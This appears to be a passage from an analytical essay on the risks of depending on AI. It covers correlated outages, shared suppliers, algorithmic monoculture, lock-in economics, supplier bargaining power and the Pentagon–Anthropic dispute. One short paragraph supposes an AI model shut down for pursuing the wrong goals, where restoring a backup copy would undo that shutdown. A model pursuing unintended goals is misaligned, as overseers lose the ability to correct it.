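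Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that one company's service could back up another's. But in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of all days. Seven days is a small number, so the difference may be due to chance, or the weekday pattern in outages may explain it.

### What AI suppliers share

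A model's customers all depend on one company, even if they use its products in different ways. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. A hospital whose software connects directly to Anthropic's models therefore gets little protection against outages from having its staff use Claude in a browser as well. Businesses also have few companies to choose from. At the end of 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of what businesses spent on access to language models.

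Most AI companies rent at least some of their computers from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world's cloud market in 2025. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, a 2025 study of Microsoft's services, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in its language model services, so infrastructure deserves at least as much attention as the models. But customers of one cloud provider don't share all its faults, because it has many data centres that can fail separately. Anthropic and Character.AI, a chatbot company, both used Google's cloud, yet Claude and Character.AI never had an outage on the same day in Chu and colleagues' records. Chance alone would have produced only about two such days, so this is weak evidence at best that companies sharing a cloud provider fail separately.

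Different AI systems can depend on the same network service to connect users to the data centres. One such service, Cloudflare, relays and protects traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Someone who paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both, although the models were working.

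Chips are probably the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. If its factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so users would have time to adapt. A fault in the software that controls one designer's chips could do damage much faster.

A power cut stops a data centre if its backup generators also fail, though a supplier with data centres on several grids can keep running fewer copies of its AI systems. The danger is greater if the grid also depends on AI. If engineers needed AI to restart the grid and the AI needed the grid's electricity, neither could be restarted without the other.

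According to Notebookcheck, it is nearly impossible for customers to tell which of these parts their suppliers share. A hospital with three contracts may therefore not know whether to expect 32 seconds of downtime a year or nine hours.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends its customers new rules for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent rules that required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st piece.

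CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to businesses that run critical services. The insurance company Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Airlines lost an estimated $143 million each on average, and manufacturers $6 million. Insurance probably covered no more than 10% to 20% of the total.

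TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that there was no automatic fix for the affected computers and that technicians had to start some of them in a special safe mode. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little more than an hour. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the error. Customers can therefore take much longer to recover from a mistake than the supplier takes to correct it.

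The faulty rules were separate from CrowdStrike's AI models, but a bad update to an AI model could spread in the same way. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and waits before sending them to more. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. This precaution works well against crashes, which appear at once, but less well against a model that makes a rare billing error nobody notices for six months, because every customer has the update by then.

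### What financial regulators say about shared suppliers

Banks already have to consider what happens if many of them fail together, so financial regulators have studied shared AI suppliers more closely than most other regulators have. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers in a 2025 report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*. It groups the vulnerabilities under criticality, concentration and substitutability, which are roughly how badly a bank needs the service, how many other banks use the same supplier, and how easily the bank could replace it. Criticality and substitutability resemble dependence as defined here, while concentration affects how many banks would be in trouble at once.

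The European Central Bank reached a similar view in November 2026. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a study in the review found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. If one bank uses a model to assess borrowers and another uses the same model to detect fraud, an outage would stop both. Banks are also exposed through the businesses they lend to. A bank that uses no AI could still suffer if an AI failure stopped payments to a hundred hospitals it had lent to.

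Regulators currently worry more about deliberate attacks than accidents. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk from the most capable AI models the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey urged banks and technology companies to prepare for simultaneous disruption through technology they share. AI can help attackers find flaws faster, so companies have to install security updates faster. But CrowdStrike's precaution depends on updating slowly. A company that tests each update for a week is safer from faulty updates, but attackers get an extra week to use the flaw the update was meant to fix.

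The FSB proposed twelve practices for financial institutions in June 2026, and the last two cover cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). But good practice at each bank can only partly address concentration. A bank that moves to the most reliable supplier reduces its own risk. If every bank does the same, each will fail less often than before, but a failure at the shared supplier will affect all of them at once.

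### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Similarly, many people or firms may rely on the same algorithm to make decisions, which is called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

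In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose two hospitals are choosing from three candidates, only one of whom is good. A hospital's own interview panel ranks her first 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets this wrong, she is equally likely to come second or third.

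If both hospitals use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own panels, one of them hires her 88% of the time, because the second panel may recognise her after the first has missed her. Yet each hospital does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does:

| This hospital uses | Chance of hiring her if the other uses its panel | Chance of hiring her if the other uses the algorithm |
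|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Both therefore choose the algorithm and end up with a 42.5% chance each, when they could have had 44%. This small loss is consistent with a later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which put an upper limit on the harm in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither model covers a failure that stops hiring altogether.

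Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the protection gained from using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

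These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. One-third is the right baseline only if all three wrong answers are equally tempting. If one is more tempting than the others, even two people answering independently may well both choose it. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because two models that were both right would be counted as making the same error.

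Shared errors make AI models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues had models mark one another's answers and found that the models overrated weaker ones, partly because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. The team also simulated twenty employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with an expected 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Part of that gap presumably reflects models correctly rejecting unsuitable applicants.

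Copies of a single model have even more errors in common. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave fifty forecasting questions to groups of ten copies and measured the correlation between their errors, ρ. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

The average correlation between copies was 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. The group of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. An office of forty clerks has some protection against error because one of them may notice what the others missed, but a hospital gets almost none of that protection by running more copies of the same model.

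### How far backups, rivals and open-weight models help

Human labour has common-cause failures too. A pandemic, a strike or a snowstorm can keep a whole department at home, and clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake. But AI models, unlike people, can be copied and restored. An AI company can keep copies of a model in several countries, return to an older version if an update fails, and restart thousands of copies at once. In Chu and colleagues' records, the typical failure lasted about an hour, which is less time than many firms need to replace a sick employee. More than 90% were over within ten hours, though 6% to 8% lasted more than a day.

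Rival suppliers and open-weight models add to this protection. Several companies sell models of similar ability, so a hospital whose software works with two of them can switch in minutes. It could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where it would work without the supplier, the cloud or an internet connection. According to Notebookcheck, models that run on ordinary devices are worse than large cloud models but more useful in an outage than a second subscription. A weaker model might handle most routine claims and leave the difficult ones until the main service returned. A well-prepared hospital could therefore be safer from ordinary breakdowns with AI than it was with clerks.

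However, a second supplier needs enough spare computers to take on the extra work. Suppose three equally large suppliers each use 80% of their capacity and one fails. If its customers split evenly between the other two, each would need 120% of its capacity, so a sixth of all the work would go undone or both services would slow down for everyone. To absorb the failure, every supplier would have to leave a third of its computers idle in normal times. That is expensive during a chip shortage, when customers will pay for every hour of computing time.

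The defences also differ in which failures they cover:

| Failure | Backup of the same model | Second supplier | Open-weight model on the hospital's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or damaged file | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Bankruptcy of one supplier, or an order against it | Fails if only the supplier can run the model | Helps | Helps |
| Breakdown of a cloud or network service | Helps if the copy runs elsewhere | Helps if it uses different services | Helps |
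| Power cut at the hospital | Fails without a generator | Fails without a generator | Fails without a generator |
| Mistake that most models make | Fails | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Ban on all highly capable models | Fails | Fails | Helps only if the ban exempts it |

Most failures so far belong in the first three rows, where the defences are good and fairly cheap. Those in the last two rows are the most likely to turn dependence into a disaster, since they could affect every hospital for months. Using a different kind of model might help with shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many models can be equally accurate at a task and still give different answers in individual cases. A hospital could therefore choose a backup that makes different mistakes from the main system, without necessarily giving up accuracy.

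Backups of a model are least useful if people have shut it down because it was pursuing the wrong goals. Every copy would have the same goals, so restoring one would undo the shutdown. Another company's model might be safe, but if its developers had trained it in a similar way, someone would have to check it for the same fault before hospitals could rely on it. Until then, hospitals would need staff who could do the work themselves.

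## Why leaving AI can be harder than adopting it

A translation agency that uses AI for product manuals may be able to change its AI supplier in a day. A technician connects the agency's software to another company's model, runs two hundred old jobs through it and compares the results. Returning to human translators would be much harder. The agency once employed sixty of them and charged 15 cents a word. It now keeps four people to check the AI's drafts and charges 3 cents, as its competitors do. If it rehired its translators, it would have to charge 15 cents again, and most of its customers would leave. An owner who wanted the old business back because it made more profit would be locked in to AI, though not to any one supplier. A second contract or an open-weight model would protect her from a supplier's failure, but neither would help her return to human staff.

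### Increasing returns

A technology can become hard to replace simply because many people have already adopted it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies then do little to change the outcome.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version, has two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They choose one at a time, in random order, and never change their minds. Each technology is worth this much to a buyer:

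value of A = a + r·n_A
value of B = b + r·n_B

Here a and b are the values the buyer places on each technology on its own, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. Earlier adopters can add value because manufacturers learn from their experience or it is useful to have the same equipment as other people.

Suppose buyers value their favourite at 10 and the other at 6, and r is 0.5. At first, people buy their favourite. But if A happens to get more than eight buyers ahead, its lead is worth more than 4, so even people who prefer B choose A, and so does everyone after them. While the two are level, a subsidy of just over 4 would bring every buyer to B. Once A is 100 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B would need a subsidy of more than 46 to choose it.

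Nuclear power may be an example of a technology becoming dominant because of an early lead. Cowan (1990) found that light-water reactors came to dominate the market despite being considered inferior to other designs. The US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a long lead by the time anyone wanted reactors for civilian power.

Arthur's model describes competition between two new technologies, so it fits competition between AI suppliers better than a choice between AI and people. But human work can have increasing returns too. While most agencies employ translators, universities teach translation, experienced translators are easy to hire, and busy agencies can pass work to one another. Each agency that switches to AI slightly reduces these advantages for the rest. The last agency with human translators may have to stop using them even if they are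 as good as ever.

### Switching costs

Customers face a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) gives the examples of moving a bank account and learning a new computer program. According to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), sellers gain power over customers who face such costs, and compete for it in advance with introductory offers and price wars.

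In an earlier example, a hospital paid $30,000 to train an AI on its own billing procedures. If none of that training carries over to a rival's model, the supplier can overcharge the hospital by almost $30,000 in total before switching becomes worthwhile. A supplier that expects to do this can afford to offer a $30,000 discount at the start. In the simplest economic models, the discount and the overcharge cancel out. Klemperer thinks customers usually end up worse off, because sellers would rather exploit their existing customers than cut prices to attract their rivals' customers. He admits there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though limited laboratory evidence suggests that switching costs raise profits.

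A rival AI company might pay the hospital's switching cost to win the contract, but nobody has the same reason to pay for the hospital's return to human clerks. Klemperer points out that competition tends to favour a technology with an owner over one without, such as the free operating system Linux, because an owner can sell cheaply at first and recover the money later. Nobody owns the skill of billing clerks either, so a company that paid to train forty of them could not stop them from taking jobs elsewhere. Competition among AI companies may therefore free the hospital from any one supplier while making it harder to leave AI, because clerks look even more expensive by comparison. The hospital would also have to pay to rebuild whatever skills its former clerks had lost.

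### Work rebuilt around the technology

The historian Thomas Hughes used "momentum" to describe how a large technical system becomes harder to redirect as it grows. In *Networks of Power*, he attributed part of this momentum to the companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools that grow up around the system (quoted in Understanding Society, *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020).

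Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, retells another historian's account of the heavy plough, which medieval peasants adopted for the wet soils of northern Europe. The plough needed eight oxen, more than most peasants owned, so they pooled their animals and combined their land into large open fields. The fields became long and narrow because the new plough did not have to cross them twice. A village council decided when to plough and plant. A peasant who wanted to go back to the old two-ox plough would have needed a square field and a village that no longer farmed together.

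Hughes's research on ships provides a second example. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed the magnetic compass, so inventors developed the gyrocompass. A captain who disliked the gyrocompass could not simply return to the old compass, because the ship still had an iron hull and electric motors.

Billing could also become too complex for people, as in Kaczynski's account. If insurers revised their rules every night in a form only software could read, even clerks who had kept up their skills could no longer do the work.

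Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), he describes how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for years. But their towns did not yet rely on electricity, and refusing a technology is much easier than removing one that people already depend on.

### Knowing too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in controlling technology (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could predict what cars would do to the air.

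The hospital faces a small version of this dilemma. It could easily give the work back to its clerks in its first year with AI, but evidence of a problem might not appear until most of them had left.

To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended having several technical options available and preferring systems made of many small units to those made of a few very large ones, so that people can correct a mistake without replacing everything. AI is hard to classify this way because a copy serving one hospital looks like a small unit but shares its flaws with every other copy of the same model. Genus and Stirling add that people can learn from similar past decisions before they know much about a new technology. For example, a hospital considering billing AI can learn from factories that could not return to steam once they had rebuilt around electric motors, without waiting for ten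 years of data on the AI itself.

### Two traps that need different exits

Suppose every translation agency would prefer a world without AI. Each earns 10 a year while all of them use it. An agency that leaves alone earns 2, because its rivals undercut it, but each would earn 12 if all of them left. Nobody leaves, even though everyone would be better off if everyone did. What the agencies should do about it depends on how much one of them could earn by going back to AI after all the others had given it up:

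| Situation | Earnings if returning alone is unattractive | Earnings if returning alone is attractive |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies use AI | 10 each | 10 each |
| One agency leaves alone | 2 for that agency | 2 for that agency |
| All agencies leave | 12 each | 12 each |
| One agency then returns to AI alone | 11 for that agency | 14 for that agency |

If an agency that went back to AI alone would earn 11, it is better off staying out with the others and earning 12. This might happen if large customers split their manuals among several agencies and want them all to work in the same way. The agencies then only need to leave together once, for example by agreeing to stop on the same date, and none has a reason to break the agreement afterwards. Similarly, when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, no driver gained by going back once everyone had switched.

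If an agency that returned to AI alone would earn 14, the same agreement fails. One agency goes back, undercuts the rest and takes their customers. The others follow, and soon they are all earning 10 again. To prevent this, somebody has to keep checking for AI use and penalize it by more than 2 for as long as AI remains cheaper. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by breaking an agreement that benefits all of them.

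A few agencies that know one another well might manage to stay off AI without an outside enforcer. An agency that cheats gains 2 a year until the others notice, then loses 2 a year once they have all gone back to AI. The threat of this loss works poorly among thousands of agencies, because one can easily use AI in secret.

Before anyone leaves, the two situations look the same, because in both every agency earns 10 and keeps using AI while saying it would rather stop. The best clue to which one applies is why agencies use AI. A single coordinated exit may hold if they use it mainly to be compatible with everyone else, but it won't if they use it to undercut one another. The gap between 3 cents and 15 cents a word suggests that translation is in the second situation.

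The example counts only what agencies earn. Their customers would pay five times as much after the exit, so an agreement that rescued the agencies could easily do more harm than good. It would also closely resemble an illegal cartel. A government considering such an exit would need a reason that matters to people outside the industry, such as the danger that nobody could translate if the AI failed.

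### When more delegation makes the results worse

People who use AI at work face a similar choice about whether to check its output or accept it with little scrutiny, which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) calls delegation. Checking takes effort, and people who do it can fall behind colleagues who don't. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma in society at large. In a small group with a shared goal, agreeing on standards for AI use can be a coordination problem, which members can often solve by talking. The payoffs in Hila's two games are ranked in the same order as the agencies' earnings in the two columns above.

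To describe the long-run result, Hila adapts Arthur's equation:

U_A = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A

U_A is the value to one person of delegating, n_A is the number of people who delegate, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort required, and r is again the benefit from each other person who does the same. In Arthur's version, the first term was a fixed number. In Hila's version, quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread undetected and people lose the ability to recognise them. Delegation can therefore remain the best choice for each person while the results get worse for everyone.

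In a made-up example, each of 100 people either checks everything or delegates. Checking gives a quality of 10 for an effort of 2. Delegating takes an effort of 1, but its quality falls steadily from 10 when nobody delegates to 4 when everyone does. People who check also gain r from each person who checks.

| Situation | Value if r = 0.04 | Value if r = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone delegates | 8 | 10 |
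| One person checks, the rest delegate | 5.04 for the checker | 5.06 for the checker |
| Everyone checks | 9 | 11 |
| One person delegates, the rest check | 9.98 for the delegator | 10 for the delegator |

In both columns, people get stuck delegating even though they would all do better if everyone checked. An agreement to check would hold with r at 0.06 but break down with r at 0.04, because someone who delegates alone would then get 9.98 instead of 9. Hila concludes that mass adoption produces a prisoner's dilemma, which is the trap at 0.04, but the equation allows either kind depending on r, which nobody has measured.

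Nobody has measured the fall in quality either. Hila argues for it without data, and adds that quality may rise at first and decline only after adoption passes some unknown threshold. It is just as easy to defend the opposite assumption, since Arthur expected many technologies to improve with use as their makers learned from experience. In the Turkish school experiment, students who relied on AI learned less, which gives Hila's argument some support, but the experiment did not test whether one student's results get worse when other students delegate. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing error rates among users of the same model in professions where delegation is rare and in those where it is common.

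Dividing quality by effort is also a questionable way to measure value. By this formula, an answer half as good for a tenth of the effort is five times as valuable, which may be true of a routine email but can't be true of a drug dose.

Hila does not treat complete lock-in as inevitable. Some people care enough about understanding or accuracy to keep checking regardless of what others do, and employers can change the incentives with audits and disclosure rules.

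### The keyboard dispute

Some economists doubt that markets get stuck with inferior technologies, and they have focused on the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the historian Paul David argued that typists were trapped with QWERTY even though August Dvorak had patented a better layout in 1936. Few people learned Dvorak's layout because machines that used it were rare, and the machines stayed rare because few people had learned it. David repeated a claim from a US Navy study that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

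*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. A Navy study had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and 18 on QWERTY. Speeds rose by 75% in the Dvorak group and 28% in the QWERTY group, but the study calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's apparent gain by almost half. August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor, was the Navy's top expert on such studies at the time and reportedly ran this one himself.

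The QWERTY keyboard is poor evidence that people get locked into inferior technology. In a government test in the 1950s, ten typists who switched to the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received extra training on QWERTY. The experiment was small, and it tested whether experienced typists should switch, not what beginners should learn. But later studies of hand movements found differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts, and QWERTY had serious competitors in the 1880s, when few typists were committed to any layout.

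Klemperer replies that, whichever keyboard is better, the market never tested whether waiting for a superior layout would have been worthwhile. In the 1800s there was a fair chance that someone would later invent one, but nothing could have persuaded early typists to wait. Klemperer also thinks most economists reject the sceptics' broader view that such effects rarely matter.

The sceptics have some experimental support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found none. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists". This suggests people can coordinate on a better product when one is available, but a laboratory market cannot reproduce the disappearance of a profession.

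### Technologies that people gave up

Liebowitz and Margolis also note that personal computers replaced mainframes, computers replaced typewriters, and Windows replaced the older operating system DOS, even though the older technologies were widely used. These cases are good evidence that a dominant AI company can lose its position. They are much weaker evidence that users can leave AI, because in each case people moved to something newer, while the translation agency would be going back to something older and more expensive.

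Governments have forced out some widely used technologies. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the refrigerator and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in those gases with countries that didn't join, which provided the lasting enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Germany got almost 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in 2023. Germany was able to give up nuclear power even though the industry had never moved away from the light-water design that Cowan studied, which Germany's own reactors used. With AI, the reverse could happen, and users might change models every few months but be unable to stop using AI.

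In both cases substitutes existed, and engineers had years to introduce them. Germany could make electricity from wind, coal and gas, but hospitals would need trained clerks to replace their AI. These successes suggest that an industry could phase out AI slowly and with planning, but they give little reassurance that it could manage without AI suddenly.

### Does it count as lock-in if AI is better?

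Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people use the word "lock-in" for very different situations. An early choice with lasting effects may turn out as well as any other would have, or it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people knew of a feasible better option and did not take it. If organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, they do not consider switching a better option.

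On this reasoning, people who use AI because it does the work better aren't locked in, even if they can no longer return to the old method. That is right, because lock-in requires that users would prefer an alternative. Few people would say that farmers are locked in to tractors, for example. But the sceptics' point does little to weaken the claim about dependence, because a failure would harm a hospital that likes its billing AI just as much as one that dislikes it.

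An organisation that has relied on AI for years may also be unable to compare it fairly with human workers. A hospital that has hired no billing clerks for ten years might test its AI against the three who remain, all out of practice, and find the AI far better. That test wouldn't show how the AI compares with forty clerks who do the work regularly. Most hospitals would probably still choose AI for billing. The choice is less obvious for work in which customers value human judgement, and it becomes harder to assess as the people who could provide a fair comparison retire.

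Users who are satisfied with an AI system can also suddenly find themselves trapped in it. Suppose researchers discover that a popular model has been approving fraudulent claims undetected. Hospitals that had never wanted to leave would want to leave immediately, and switching costs they had ignored for years would start to matter. They would have to choose between sending out bills they could not trust and sending none. Whether Liebowitz and Margolis would call this a market failure depends on what the hospitals could have known, and what precautions they could have afforded, when they bought the system.

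## Who gains power when AI cannot be switched off

A supplier whose customers cannot work without its AI can charge far more than the service costs to run. Suppose a supplier earns $500,000 a year running a hospital's billing, and losing the service overnight would cost the hospital $10 million before new clerks were ready. If the supplier threatens to cut off the service unless the hospital pays extra, the hospital is better off paying any sum below $10 million.

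The sum they settle on depends on how patient and skilled each side is. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two equally strong bargainers, in which both gain the same amount from reaching a deal. The extra payment is then:

t = (H − S)/2

H is the hospital's loss if the service stops, and S is the supplier's.

| Situation | Hospital's loss (H) | Supplier's loss (S) | Extra payment (t) |
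|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has no alternative | $10 million | $0.5 million | $4.75 million |
| A rival supplier can take over within a week | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | A discount of $0.1 million |
| No alternative, but twenty similar customers would leave in alarm | $10 million | $10.5 million | A discount of $0.25 million |

Competition between suppliers limits each one's leverage, even over a hospital that could not manage a month without some kind of AI. A supplier's reputation also protects the hospital, but only if the supplier's twenty other customers can leave. Hospitals that have kept their clerks therefore help protect those that haven't.

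The earlier limit of almost $30,000 on what a supplier could overcharge assumes that the hospital has time to switch suppliers. A supplier that can stop the service without notice can demand much more. A contract can rule out threats to stop the service until it expires.

### Threats that cost too much to carry out

A regulator may be unable to make a credible threat against a supplier that hospitals depend on. Suppose most hospitals use a billing model that overcharges patients by $5 billion a year. The regulator orders the supplier to spend $100 million on a fix, and the only penalty the law allows is to suspend the model. Suspension would cost the supplier $2 billion and the hospitals $50 billion, ten times what the fault costs patients in a year. The supplier can guess that the regulator won't suspend the model, so it can ignore the order. Governments had a similar problem in 2008 with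 banks whose collapse would have severely damaged the wider economy.

A $300 million fine would work better than suspending the model everywhere. It is large enough to make the fix worthwhile for the supplier, and because it interrupts nobody's billing, the supplier has reason to believe the regulator will impose it. The regulator could also suspend the model in one small region at a time. Dependence makes a full suspension hard to use, but it need not leave a government powerless over a company.

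### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over how much say a supplier should have in how the military uses its AI. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two court rulings on the dispute, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

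On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who would never have "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to. The court noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump said "We don't need it" and told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

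Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic complained in court that it had to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon banned other contractors from using it. This suggests that the Pentagon could bear losing Claude on a planned schedule but would have found an overnight loss awkward.

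Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than their dispute suggested. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce its terms by technical means. The government first claimed that Anthropic could get into the deployed system, then backed away from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound.

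The California court rejected this on 27 August. It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the law he had based it on. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the government in the parallel case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

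An appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude carried a national-security risk. Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had worried at the hearing that the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

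The rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is weak evidence that an AI supplier can dictate to a government. Anthropic refused to sell on certain terms and lost the customer, as expected when the buyer has alternatives. The case is stronger evidence of the power governments have over suppliers at home. Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

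Katsas's worry about unpredictability applies to every supplier of black-box models, including whichever one replaces Anthropic, so it is harder to escape than a contract term. A government can avoid one company's terms by switching to another supplier, but unless it trains its own models, some company will always have shaped how they behave.

### Countries that rent their AI from abroad

A French hospital with contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is well protected against a price demand from any one of them, but has no protection against an American order like that of June 2026 if the order binds all three. A foreign government therefore has to consider what both the United States and each company would lose by cutting off its country's access.

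Countries that depend on foreign AI can sometimes threaten to withhold something in return. Making advanced AI chips requires lithography machines from very few suppliers, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. By Elliott and Jackson's measure of one country's power over another, this gives the Netherlands considerable leverage for its size. But the machines ASML has already sold would keep working for some time after it stopped selling new ones, while a hospital would lose its AI as soon as the provider cut it off. A country that can hold out for a year has an advantage over one that can hold out for sixty days, even if both would eventually lose the same amount.

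Some governments had begun to object to this reliance before the June order. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies. The same month, the European Parliament passed a resolution urging the EU to rely less on foreign digital technology, including AI.

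An open-weight model on domestic computers could keep a billing office running even during a foreign ban. The country would still need foreign chips to expand or replace its computers, but it would have years to find them.

### When the AI itself is at fault

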